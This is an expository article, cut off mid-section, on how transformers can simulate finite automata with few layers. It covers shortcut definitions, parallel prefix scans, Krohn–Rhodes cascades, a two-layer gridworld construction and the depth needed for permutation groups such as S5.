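# Shallow shortcut solutions in transformers that simulate finite automata

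## What is a shortcut to an automaton?

A finite automaton is a machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state, which can take only finitely many values. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, instead process a whole sequence at once, usually with far fewer layers than the sequence has symbols. A shortcut is a transformer or other neural network that outputs every state the automaton would pass through, but computes them in parallel instead of taking one step per symbol. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) formally defined shortcuts, proved that they exist for every finite automaton, and found that ordinary training often produces them.

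Much of the interest in automata comes from state tracking. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) describes a state-tracking problem as one in which a text specifies a sequence of updates to the world, and the task is to say what the world looks like after the last update. Its examples are following the pieces on a chessboard from a list of moves, evaluating Python code, and working out who holds which coin after some trades. A finite automaton is about the simplest machine for which we can state such problems exactly.

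### Semiautomata and simulation

The formal object is a semiautomaton, which is an automaton without the rule that turns states into outputs. It consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite input alphabet Σ, and a transition function δ that gives the next state from the current state and symbol. From a starting state q_0 and an input sequence σ_1, …, σ_T, it produces the states q_1, …, q_T by the rule

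q_t = δ(q_{t-1}, σ_t).

A network simulates the semiautomaton at length T if it outputs the whole list q_1, …, q_T correctly for every possible input of that length. A network that is right on 99.9% of inputs does not simulate it in this strict sense, though people often use the word for trained networks that come close.

Parity is the smallest interesting case. Its states are 0 and 1, and so are its symbols. The symbol 0 leaves the state alone and the symbol 1 flips it, like a light switch, so the state is 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd. On the string 10110, starting from state 0, it runs as follows:

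| Step t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol σ_t | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State q_t | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The string has three 1s, an odd number, so the last state is 1. Changing any single bit would change every state from that point on. A modular counter is a semiautomaton that adds its inputs modulo n, and parity is the simplest one, with n = 2.

The flip-flop is a one-bit memory with two states, 1 and 2, and three input symbols: write 1, write 2, and leave alone. Its state is always the most recently written value, so the input "write 2, leave, leave, write 1, leave" gives the states 2, 2, 2, 1, 1. Each write makes all earlier input irrelevant, unlike in parity, where every earlier bit still matters. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) treats the flip-flop as a minimal unit of sequential computation, because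 any algorithm that stores something in memory needs one.

S5, the group of all permutations of five objects, is the standard hard case. The states are the 120 possible orderings of the objects, and each symbol is a permutation. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) give an example in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* Start with ABCDE. The permutation 42315 moves the first object to fourth place, the second to second place and so on, which gives DBCAE. Applying 12534 to that gives DBAEC. Applying the same two permutations in the opposite order gives EBDAC, so the number of times each permutation occurs doesn't determine the final ordering. Li and colleagues chose permutations as their test case because many other tracking tasks, including simulating any finite automaton, reduce to permuting five or more objects.

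*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) matches all three to operations in ordinary code. The flip-flop corresponds to overwriting a variable with a fixed value (x = 4), modular counters to updating a variable from itself (x = x + 5, where x has a limited range), and groups such as S5 to swapping the contents of variables.

Each symbol defines a map from states to states. In parity, 0 leaves the state unchanged and 1 swaps the two states. In the flip-flop, "write 2" sends both states to 2, so the earlier state cannot be recovered. Reading two symbols in a row composes their maps. The maps that arise this way, together with the identity, form a monoid, which is a set with an associative operation and an identity element. Because composition is associative, grouping four maps as (ab)(cd) gives the same result as composing them from left to right,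 and ab and cd can be computed in parallel.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps a hidden vector and updates it once per symbol using h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t), where u_t is the vector for the current symbol. This has the same form as the rule for q_t, so if g can represent δ, the network can simulate the semiautomaton by applying the same g at every step. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a one-layer RNN learned to compose permutations, but transformers with a fixed number of layers failed to do so as sequences grew. Recurrence is slow, however, because the T updates have to happen one after another.

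A transformer layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. At position t it computes a query vector, takes the inner product of that query with a key vector from every position j up to t, and turns these scores into weights α_{t,j} by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Its output is the weighted average of the value vectors v_j:

output_t = Σ_{j≤t} α_{t,j} v_j.

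If nearly all the attention weight falls on one position, the head effectively copies the vector there. This is called hard attention, and it suits the flip-flop, where the task is to retrieve the latest write. If the weight spreads over many positions, the head outputs an average of their vectors. This suits parity, because multiplying the average of the first t bits by t gives the number of 1s.

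The second part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that applies the same nonlinear function to the vector at each position separately. It can transform the information attention has brought to that position, for instance by reducing a count modulo 2. The network also adds position encodings to its input to mark where each symbol is in the sequence.

Each output of a layer depends only on vectors from the layer below, so the hardware can compute all T outputs at once. The depth, meaning the number of computations that must happen in sequence, is therefore proportional to the number of layers L and does not change with T. Liu and colleagues point out that a transformer may have as few as six layers, while its context can be thousands of tokens long. This parallel computation is fast but poorly suited to state tracking. As Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe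 in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, the state needs an update at every input, but the depth available per token stays fixed however long the sequence gets.

A transformer with enough layers could still copy the recurrent method, and Li and colleagues describe an algorithm for this. Position t keeps its symbol until layer t. By then the previous state has reached the neighbouring position, and layer t applies δ to that state and the symbol. Each layer computes the state at one more position, so a hundred symbols need about a hundred layers, and a six-layer network could compute the states for only the first handful of symbols.

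### The definition, and why width matters

Suppose that for every length T, a network f_T simulates the semiautomaton at that length. Liu and colleagues call this family of networks a shortcut if its depth is o(T), which means that depth divided by T tends to zero as T grows. A family with T/2 layers is not a shortcut, but families with √T layers, log T layers or a constant number of layers are. For a million symbols, √T is 1,000 and the base-2 logarithm is about 20. Logarithmic depth is enough for every finite semiautomaton. Constant depth is enough for many, including parity and the flip-flop, but probably not for S5.

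Since a shortcut is a family of networks, one for each input length, the network for 100 symbols may have different weights from the network for 101 and may well fail on the longer input. A trained transformer, however, is a single network with a fixed number of layers. Informally, calling it a shortcut means that it gets the automaton's states right with far fewer layers than there are symbols.

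Limiting only depth would admit trivial solutions, so width, the number of units that compute in parallel at each position, must be limited too. Otherwise a network of constant depth could store the answers to all |Σ|^T inputs in a lookup table. For parity at length 100, the table would have 2^100 entries, more than 10^30. A network could also use √T layers, each processing a chunk of √T symbols. Unless the layers exploit the automaton's structure, each needs a width at least on the order of |Σ|^√T to cover every possible chunk. For binary inputs, that is about a thousand at T = 100 and 2^100 at T = 10,000.

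Liu and colleagues therefore require width to grow at most polynomially in T, |Q| and |Σ|. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) raise the same concern about transformer theory in general, citing earlier work by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky: if width can grow freely with the input, one position can collect the entire sequence and its MLP can do the remaining computation, so depth no longer matters. Liu and colleagues also limit numerical precision to on the order of log T bits per number, because a single real number with unlimited digits can carry an unlimited amount of information.

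### The other meaning of "shortcut"

In most of machine learning, "shortcut" is a term of criticism. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses it for decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions. These rules typically rely on a spurious cue.

The flip-flop shows how different the two meanings can be. Suppose that write 1, write 2 and leave alone are equally likely at every step, and that a network bases its answer only on the last ten symbols. The chance that none of those ten is a write is (1/3)^10, or about one in 59,000, so the network would score almost perfectly on random test sequences. But after ten or more "leave alone" symbols in a row, it could only guess, so this statistical shortcut does not simulate the flip-flop. A network whose attention finds the latest write anywhere in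 the sequence also uses very few layers, but it is correct on every input.

Liu and colleagues argue that both meanings of "shortcut" apply when a network has only partly learned a computational shortcut. A network can compute parity exactly by counting the 1s, although the automaton itself never computes that count. In random strings of 100 bits, the count nearly always lies between 35 and 65. If the network is trained on such strings and its MLP learns to tell odd from even only in that range, the network will fail on strings with counts outside it.

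Whether anyone notices that a network fails to simulate the automaton depends on the test. In-distribution testing uses new sequences from the same random process as the training sequences. In the main experiments of Liu and colleagues, each sequence had 100 symbols, and in most tasks each symbol was drawn uniformly from the alphabet. Training used at most a million of the more than 10^30 possible sequences, so a good score could not come from memorization. Out-of-distribution testing keeps δ the same but draws the inputs differently, for example with many more 1s than 0s. A network that simulates the automaton at length 100 is right on every input of that length, so a single failure at that length shows that training did not find a simulator.

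Length generalization means correct output on sequences longer than any in training. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers commonly take it as a sign that a network has learned an algorithm rather than a heuristic tied to a particular length. The definition of a shortcut doesn't require length generalization, so a shortcut that simulates an automaton exactly at length 100 may fail at length 101.

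### Representing, learning and generalizing

A transformer can represent a solution if some setting of its weights solves the task. Mathematicians prove this by writing down the weights, without training. The transformer learns the solution if training on examples finds such weights, or at least weights that do well on inputs from the training distribution. It generalizes if the trained network still works on unusual or longer inputs. If no weights represent a solution, training cannot find an exact one, but the existence of such weights doesn't mean training will find them. Much confusion about what transformers "can" do comes from conflating these claims.

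For example, one layer can represent parity by counting the ones and reducing modulo 2, if its MLP widens with the input length T. But when Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on parity, the models failed to fit even the training data. The training set had 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, of which only 256 are possible. Training accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 59.1% across five runs, where guessing gives about 50%. They conclude that the main obstacle is optimization rather than what the architecture can express.

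Liu and colleagues reached over 99% in-distribution accuracy on parity at length 100, taking the best of 20 runs. The set-ups differ in several ways, but one difference that probably matters a lot is that Liu and colleagues gave the network the correct state after every symbol during training, while Altabaa and colleagues asked for one answer per string. Whether a transformer can learn parity therefore depends on what the training data contain.

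Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, try to measure the gap between representing a task and generalizing to longer inputs. They take a bounded region of weight settings for a one-layer transformer and ask what fraction of it solves a task exactly on all inputs of length n. This fraction stays roughly constant as n grows when the task is to return the first symbol, but shrinks like 1/n³ when the task is to return the symbol at a requested position. The network can represent both tasks, but when it was trained on lengths up to 51 and tested at ten times that length, its accuracy was 100% on the first task and about 60% on the second, where chance is 50%.

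For parity, the fraction is zero once n exceeds the MLP's hidden width by more than one, because a fixed number of hidden units cannot flip the output each time the number of ones increases. The one-layer construction avoids this limit because its width grows with n. The match between volume and length generalization is suggestive but inexact. It held for all but one of the task-model combinations that Zhu and Chiang compared, and their networks lack the residual connections and normalization of real transformers.

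Larger networks show a similar gap. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers extrapolate from length 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but degrade at greater lengths, even though they have the depth, width and precision to express the true solution. The paper attributes this shortfall to learning. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out every intermediate state of a semiautomaton, then gradually to omit those states and give the final one directly. Accuracy on out-of-distribution inputs fell during training as the transformers omitted more states.

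## How can a logarithmic number of layers replace a step-by-step computation?

A recurrent network cannot process symbol 500 until it has computed the state after symbol 499. But symbol 500 also defines a map from each possible current state to the next state, and this map can be computed without knowing the current state. If the automaton has three states, the map is a list of three next states. A network can compute such a list for every symbol at once, then merge neighbouring lists until each one covers the whole input up to its position.

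Ladner and Fischer used this idea in *Parallel Prefix Computation* (1980) to turn any finite-state machine into a Boolean circuit for inputs of a fixed length n, with depth proportional to log n. Their example was adding two binary numbers. The machine reads the digits from right to left, and its state is the carry. Two 0s set the carry to 0, two 1s set it to 1, and one of each leaves it unchanged, so the carry is a flip-flop. The general method produced essentially the carry-lookahead adder, a fast circuit that had seemed to depend on the details of how carries propagate.

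### Merging maps in pairs

Take an automaton with states 1, 2 and 3, and write a map on these states as three digits, so that 231 sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Let the automaton have three symbols:

- r rotates the states (231).
- s swaps states 1 and 2 (213).
- m moves state 2 to state 1 and leaves the others alone (113).

Merging two maps means sending each state through the earlier map and then through the later one. For r followed by m, state 1 goes to 2 and then to 1, state 2 goes to 3 and stays there, and state 3 goes to 1 and stays there, which gives 131. For m followed by r, the result is 221. The order of the maps matters, but they can be grouped in any way because composition is associative. The merged map is no bigger than the original maps, so a map that summarizes a thousand symbols still takes three digits.

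Now let the input be r r m s r m r s. In round 1, each position merges its map with the one directly to its left. In round 2, it merges with the map two places to the left, and in round 3, with the map four places to the left. A position with nothing that far to its left keeps its current map, which already covers every symbol from the first up to that position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
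|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | r | r | m | s | r | m | r | s |
| Map at the start | 231 | 231 | 113 | 213 | 231 | 113 | 231 | 213 |
| After round 1 | 231 | 312 | 131 | 223 | 321 | 131 | 221 | 132 |
| After round 2 | 231 | 312 | 311 | 322 | 313 | 331 | 122 | 121 |
| After round 3 | 231 | 312 | 311 | 322 | 133 | 133 | 211 | 122 |
| State, if q_0 = 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

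Position 7 covers symbols 6 and 7 after round 1, and symbols 4 to 7 after round 2. In round 3 it fetches the map 311 from position 3, which covers symbols 1 to 3, and applies its own map, 122, after it. State 1 goes to 3 and then to 2, while states 2 and 3 both go to 1 and stay there, so the combined map is 211. The last row of the table lists the first digit of each final map. Running the automaton one symbol at a time from state 1 gives the same eight states.

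Each round doubles the number of symbols a map can cover. Eight symbols take three rounds, 1,024 take 10, and a million take 20.

Hillis and Steele (1986), in *Data Parallel Algorithms*, described this schedule for the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors. They noted that the method needs an associative operation but not a commutative one, and they used it to split program text into tokens, a task a finite automaton can do. The method does redundant work. The example above takes 17 merges, while a sequential computation would take seven. For 1,024 symbols, it takes 9,217 merges instead of 1,023. Ladner and Fischer's design uses fewer than 4n merges at the same depth, but it does so by leaving many positions idle. A transformer runs every layer at every position anyway, so it gains little from this design.

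### The scan as a transformer

The first theorem of Liu and colleagues implements this scan in a transformer, with one layer per round. A transformer can simulate any semiautomaton with state set Q at length T, using

- depth O(log T),
- embedding dimension O(|Q|), meaning the length of the vector at each position,
- attention width O(|Q|), meaning the combined size of the attention heads' outputs,
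- MLP width O(|Q|²).

O(log T) means at most a constant times log T, and the other O(·) bounds work the same way. The full statement gives a depth of exactly log₂ T, rounded up, with two heads per layer and 2|Q| + 2 numbers per position. S5 has 120 states, so simulating it on 1,024 symbols takes ten layers, 242 numbers per position, and an MLP width on the order of 120², or 14,400, which are ordinary sizes for a neural network.

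In layer l, attention has to bring together two maps at every position t, the one already there and the one 2^(l-1) places to the left. The look-back distances in successive layers are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Liu and colleagues encode position t as a point on a circle, at the angle πt/T. The inner product of two such points is largest when their angles agree. One head compares the codes unchanged, so position t attends to itself. The other head first rotates all the keys by the angle that corresponds to 2^(l-1) places, so position t attends to position t − 2^(l-1). Padding positions before the input hold the map that sends every state to q_0, so that early positions also have a map to retrieve.

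The MLP then receives an earlier map g and a later map f, and must output f(g(q)) for every state q. A plain lookup table would need a row for every pair of maps, which means 729 rows for three states and 10^20 for ten. The construction avoids this by treating each state separately. For every pair of states q and q′, one unit tests whether g(q) = q′. The next layer of the MLP passes on f(q′) if the test succeeds and zero otherwise. Summing over all q′ gives f(g(q)). In the merge at position 8 in round 3, for example, g is 322 and f is 121. For state 1, only the test for q′ = 3 succeeds, so f(3) = 1 becomes the first digit of the new map. The MLP width comes from the |Q|² tests.

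These composition weights are the same in every layer and depend only on the number of states. The attention weights are less natural. Neighbouring points on the circle are so close that, at a sequence length of T = 1,024, the highest attention score exceeds the next highest by only about five millionths. To concentrate nearly all the attention on one position, the construction multiplies the scores by 100T²(log |Q| + log T), which is about 840 million for three states at this length.

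Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) show in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that a logarithmic-depth network does not need such extreme numbers. They write each position in binary, so that a wrong position always differs from the right one in at least one whole digit, however long the input is. This requires the width to grow with log n as well. They estimate that their constructions would still work for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens with activations and attention weights rounded to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, so numerical precision is not a serious obstacle to this kind of solution.

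Merging in stages also reduces the width a network needs. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that receive k elements of a finite group and must output their product. The two-layer networks they analyse must combine all k elements at once, and they prove that this requires a width exponential in k. A deeper network can repeatedly multiply adjacent pairs and finish in about log k layers.

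### One set of weights for every length

The rotation angles and the 840 million both depend on T, so Liu and colleagues' construction needs new weights for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, removed this dependence. They also kept the residual connections of a standard transformer, which add each layer's output to its input. Liu and colleagues had left these out. Residual connections make the construction harder, because a layer must explicitly erase any intermediate value that would interfere with a later one.

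Merrill and Sabharwal study how to recognize a regular language, which means deciding at the end of a string whether a given finite automaton has reached an accepting state. This requires one answer per string instead of a state after every symbol. They prove that for every regular language, there is a transformer that does this for strings of any length n. It applies the same block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times (log₂ n rounded up), then applies nine final layers. For a string of 1,024 symbols, it applies the block ten times and computes 89 layers in total, but only 17 layers have their own weights.

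A repeated block cannot use a fixed look-back distance, since the distance doubles from one pass to the next. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a flag at each position that marks it as active or inactive, with every position active at first. In each pass, every second active position merges its map with that of the active position before it, and the others become inactive. The previous active position is one place to the left in the first pass, two in the second and four in the third, so the same instruction works every time. To find every second active position, each active position counts the active positions up to and including itself and tests whether the count is even. Most of the eight layers are used to compute the remainder when this count is divided by two.

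When the length is not a power of two, some maps have no partner, and a marker at the end of the string collects them. With 13 symbols, the map for symbol 13 is left over in the first pass. The second pass merges the six pairs into three groups of four. In the third pass, the map for symbols 9 to 12 is left over, and the marker puts it in front of the map for symbol 13. The map for symbols 1 to 8 joins these last.

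If the weights can differ for each input length, the layers no longer need to compute which positions are active, and 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. For 1,024 symbols, that is 45 layers. Liu and colleagues' construction needs only ten, but it uses a simplified architecture and a deeper MLP in each layer.

The formula also works in reverse, giving a string length for a fixed depth. This is probably its most useful form, since real transformers have a fixed number of layers. A network with 32 layers can handle any regular language on strings of up to 64 symbols, and one with 80 layers, the depth of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, on strings of up to 262,144. Merrill and Sabharwal state the limit for depth d as 2^((d-9)/4) + 1, a slightly lower bound that gives 54 and about 220,000. Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding. In every version, four more layers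 double the length. The theory rules out a fixed-depth network that works at every length but implies much less about the lengths people actually use, so the common statement that transformers "cannot" track state needs a qualification.

The same argument applies to other associative operations. Merrill and Sabharwal note that if b layers can carry out such an operation on two values, then on the order of b log n layers can combine n values. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) extends the logarithmic-depth result to context-free languages, which allow unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets. For these languages, the network also needs extra blank tokens, called padding symbols, to give it room for intermediate results, and it can need a great many of them.

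### From existence to training

All of these results are about weights that someone constructs by hand. Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training needs similar depths. They trained transformers on A5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, which is about as hard as S5 for this purpose. Each model saw 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations, and for each one they recorded the last position at which it was still at least 95% accurate. At a width of 512, with between six and 24 layers, the best runs fitted the line

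depth = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

Each doubling of the length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the hand-built network. Width helped far less, since doubling it in a six-layer network added only about seven symbols to the length.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes a similar limit in small transformers trained to multiply group elements. In these networks, the number of elements tracked correctly from the start of the sequence levels off at a value set by the number of layers.

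The agreement with theory is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the trained networks perform the scan. Other methods might need depth in the same proportion, and only examining the networks' internals could distinguish them. The 95% threshold is also less strict than exact simulation, and taking the best of several runs hides how often training failed.

Training can fail even when a logarithmic-depth solution exists. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) study the task of composing k permutations of N objects, given in the input, alternating with k fixed permutations that the learner has to discover. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent this task using the same doubling trick. But they prove that if every training example has length k, any learner that relies on statistical averages over the data,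 a standard model of gradient descent, needs data or computation exponential in k. They also prove that if the data include compositions of length 1, 2, 4 and so on, gradient descent succeeds with data polynomial in N and k. It learns the short compositions first and builds the longer ones from them.

This hardness result does not apply directly to ordinary semiautomata, because they have no hidden permutations. It may still help explain why it matters so much whether training supplies the state after every symbol. When training supplies those states, each long sequence also contains short, easy problems.

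Another way to help is to build the tree into the network and train only the merging operation, as Pert, Alrajeh and Russo (2026) did in *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units*. After training on sequences of up to 40 symbols, their network scored 100% at lengths 41 to 500 on 18 of 21 regular-language tasks. A standard transformer has to learn both the merging operation and the pattern of look-backs. Brösamle and Eckstein concede that their theorem on regular languages overestimates what transformers can learn.

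### The depth still has to grow

If the number of layers is fixed, even perfect weights fail beyond a certain input length. Suppose the network in the eight-symbol example had only two layers. Its maps would be those in the row "After round 2", each covering at most four symbols. Starting from state 1, it would get the first four states right. At positions 5, 6 and 7 it would output 3, 3 and 1 instead of 1, 1 and 2. At position 8 it would output the correct state, but only by coincidence, because its map there would leave out the first four symbols.

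For some tasks, there is good reason to think that depth must grow logarithmically. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, consider a chain of k lookups, where each lookup finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and moves to the symbol that followed it. They show that depth proportional to log k is enough, and that networks of moderate size need it if a widely used conjecture about parallel computers is true. Under this conjecture, telling one cycle of N nodes from two cycles of N/2 nodes takes on the order of log N rounds of communication.

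That bound does not apply to every automaton, because the scan relies only on the fact that an automaton's maps compose. It uses ten layers to process 1,024 symbols for both parity and S5, although parity needs only one.

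## Which automata need only a fixed number of layers?

Like parity, the other modular counters and the flip-flop need only one layer, which is fewer than the scan needs. A 1965 theorem by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes shows which other automata we can build from modular counters and flip-flops, and a fixed number of layers is enough for all of them.

### Counting and remembering in one layer

At position t, uniform attention outputs the average of the first t inputs, so the MLP would have to undo division by a different number at each position. Liu and colleagues avoid this by putting a padding symbol of value 0 in front of the input. At position t, the padding gets the attention score log(2T − t) and every real symbol gets the score 0. After exponentiation, the padding contributes 2T − t to the softmax denominator and the t real symbols contribute 1 each, so the denominator is always 2T.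 Each real symbol then has weight 1/(2T), and the head outputs the running sum divided by 2T.

For example, parity on the string 10110 has T = 5. At position 4, the padding has weight 6/10 and each of the four symbols has weight 1/10. The head outputs 0.3, which represents three 1s, and the MLP must map this to state 1.

The MLP finds the remainder with a lookup table. For each possible sum, four hidden units produce a bump that equals 1 at that sum and 0 at all others, and the MLP multiplies each bump by the right remainder. A counter modulo n has at most nT possible sums, so 4nT hidden units are enough, or 800 for parity at length 100. The rest of the network is small, with one head and three numbers per position. The table is needed only because standard hidden units are piecewise linear. A unit that computed a sine could find the remainder directly, since sin²(πs/2) is 0 for even s and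 1 for odd s, and the width would no longer depend on T.

For the flip-flop, the head has to attend to the latest write. Liu and colleagues give a write at position j the score c·j/T and a "leave alone" at position j the score c·(j/T − 1), where c is a large constant. Every write scores above zero, every "leave alone" scores zero or less, and later writes score higher than earlier ones. On the input "write 2, leave, leave, write 1, leave", the scores divided by c are 0.2, −0.6, −0.4, 0.8 and 0. Position 5 attends to position 4 and outputs 1. Position 3 can attend only to the first three symbols, so it attends to position 1 and outputs 2. Before the first write, the head attends to "leave alone" symbols, which all carry the starting state.

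Softmax attention never puts all its weight on one position, so c must be large enough to make the rest negligible. With c = T log(16|Q|T), any other position gets at most 1/(16|Q|T) as much weight as the latest write, and the MLP can round the error away. The same design works for a memory that holds any number of values.

### Building larger automata from these parts

Many automata combine counting with resets. For example, a counter modulo 3 might have two symbols, + to add 1 and R to reset to 0. A network can first count the + symbols modulo 3, ignoring the resets. A flip-flop head then finds the latest reset and copies the count from that position, and the MLP subtracts it from the current count. On the input + + R + +, the counts are 1, 2, 2, 0, 1. At the last position the count is 1 and the count at the reset was 2, so the state is 1 − 2, which is 2 modulo 3 and matches the two + symbols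 after the reset.

The general way to combine automata is the cascade product. It arranges them in a fixed order. The first automaton reads the input, and each later one reads the input together with the states of the automata before it. Nothing flows backwards. Formally, the i-th automaton receives the symbol

φ_i(q^(1), …, q^(i−1), σ),

where φ_i is a finite lookup table. A counter modulo 4, for example, is a cascade of two parity automata that hold the two binary digits of the count. The low digit flips whenever the input is 1. The high digit flips when the input is 1 and the low digit is already 1, which is the usual carry.

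In a transformer, one group of layers computes the first automaton's states at all positions, an MLP looks up φ_2 at each position, and the next group of layers runs the second automaton on the result. The number of layers therefore depends on the length of the cascade, not the length of the input.

Krohn and Rhodes proved that a cascade of flip-flops and simple groups can simulate any finite semiautomaton. A simple group does not break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number does not factor. The commutative simple groups are the counters modulo a prime, and the smallest non-commutative one is A5, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects. A semiautomaton is solvable if its cascade needs only flip-flops and counters.

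### Three objects

The permutations of three objects form the group S3. The order of the inputs matters in S3, so counting them is not enough, but S3 is still solvable.

Three objects, A, B and C, start in places 0, 1 and 2 around a ring. The symbol r moves every object one place forward, and the object in place 2 moves to place 0. The symbol s swaps the objects in places 1 and 2. The ordering is determined by where A is and whether A, B and C run around the ring in their original direction or in reverse. Only s changes the direction, so the parity of the number of s symbols determines it.

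The place of A takes more work. If A is in place p, then r moves it to p + 1 and s moves it to −p, both modulo 3. Every s therefore reverses the effect of all the rotations before it. An r at position i contributes +1 to the place at time t if an even number of s symbols come between i and t, and −1 otherwise. That number changes with t, which seems to rule out a single running sum. But the number of s symbols between i and t is the number up to t minus the number up to i. Let ε_i be +1 if the number of s symbols up to position i is even, and −1 if it is odd. Then

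p_t = ε_t · Σ ε_i (mod 3),

where the sum runs over all positions i ≤ t that hold an r. The terms of this sum no longer depend on t, so a modular counter can add them.

| Symbol | r | r | s | r | r | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign ε | + | + | − | − | − | + | + |
| Signed rotation | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Running sum modulo 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Place of A (sum times ε) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
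| Ordering | CAB | BCA | BAC | CBA | ACB | ABC | CAB |

Liu and colleagues do this with four layers. One computes the parities, one attaches the signs, one adds modulo 3, and one applies the final sign. Unlike the scan, this network doesn't need additional layers for longer inputs, although its MLP gets wider.

The same method handles S4, the permutations of four objects, by adding more counters. Some solvable groups can't be split into counters this directly, so Liu and colleagues use several copies of one counter and another counter to shuffle the copies. Any solvable group G needs at most 3 log₂|G| layers, which means at most 13 for S4, which has 24 elements.

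### The general theorem and its cost

Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues covers every solvable semiautomaton. A transformer can simulate it at length T, using

- depth O(|Q|² log |Q|),
- embedding dimension and attention width 2^O(|Q| log |Q|),
- MLP width |Q|^O(2^|Q|) + 2^O(|Q| log |Q|) · T.

The depth does not depend on T. The factor T in the MLP width comes entirely from the table of remainders, and periodic hidden units would remove it.

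The dependence on the number of states is much worse. For five states, the detailed version of the bound allows about 209 layers, and the MLP width includes a term of 5^32, which is more than 10^22. The scan would need that many layers only for inputs of about 2^209 symbols, so it guarantees far fewer layers at any realistic length. The width also grows faster than any polynomial in |Q|, which is more than Liu and colleagues allow in their criteria for an interesting shortcut. For one fixed automaton, the width still counts as polynomial because |Q| is constant.

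These are worst-case bounds, and parity, the flip-flop and S3 all need far less. The theorem is useful mainly for showing which automata need only a fixed number of layers. It doesn't give a quick way to find a small cascade for a given automaton. Liu and colleagues compare this to prime factorization, where knowing that the factors exist does not tell you what they are.

### A corridor in two layers

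Attention can sometimes simulate an automaton with far fewer layers than a Krohn–Rhodes cascade needs. Liu and colleagues give the example of a gridworld, in which a walker moves left or right along a corridor of n places and stays put when a wall blocks the move. Gridworlds are an extreme case for the standard decomposition, whose cascade gets deeper as the corridor gets longer. The paper's Theorem 3 gives a two-layer solution for every corridor length n and input length T.

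Adding +1 for each move right and −1 for each move left tracks the walker's position until a wall blocks a move. The sum then goes wrong because it changes while the walker stands still. But if we know a moment when the walker was at a wall, and no wall has blocked a move since, we can start from that wall and add the later moves. The problem is to find such a moment without following the whole walk.

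Take a corridor with places 0 to 3 and a walker who starts at 0.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | R | R | L | L | L | R | R | L |
| Sum of moves | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| True place | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

We find the walker's place at step 8 by going back until the sums include four different values, one for each place in the corridor. Going back to step 2 gives 0, 1, −1 and 2. The lowest sum, −1, last occurred at step 5, and the highest, 2, at step 2. The lowest is more recent, so the walker was at the left wall at step 5. The sum has risen by 1 since then, so the walker is in place 1 at step 8.

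The walker is always at a wall when the sum reaches the more recent of its two extremes. Four different sums span a range of three moves, which is the full length of the corridor. If no wall blocked a move in that stretch, the walker went from one end to the other, so it was at a wall at both extremes. If the left wall blocked a move, the sum went lower than it otherwise could have, and it reaches its lowest value only when the walker is at that wall. If the highest value comes after that, the walker has since crossed the whole corridor to the right wall. The same argument works with left and right swapped.

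The transformer's first layer computes the sums using uniform attention. The second layer has 2n − 1 heads, one for each difference from −(n − 1) to n − 1. Each head attends to the latest position where the sum differed from the current one by that amount, which is a flip-flop lookup that depends on the current sum. The MLP then compares the positions the heads have found, which requires taking the minimum of several numbers. An ordinary MLP would need either width exponential in n or depth proportional to log n to do this, so Liu and colleagues add a special pooling operation to keep the depth constant and the width moderate.

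The sum of moves can be any integer, so no component of a Krohn–Rhodes cascade can store it, because each component has only finitely many states. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) generalize this objection in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. Transformers can easily implement unlimited counting, but the classical theory does not cover it, so they build a new decomposition theory with the integers as its basic part.

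### Why five objects are different

None of these methods works for S5, because its cascade has to include A5. Theorem 4 of Liu and colleagues gives strong evidence that no other constant-depth method works either. It rests on two classes of problems from circuit theory:

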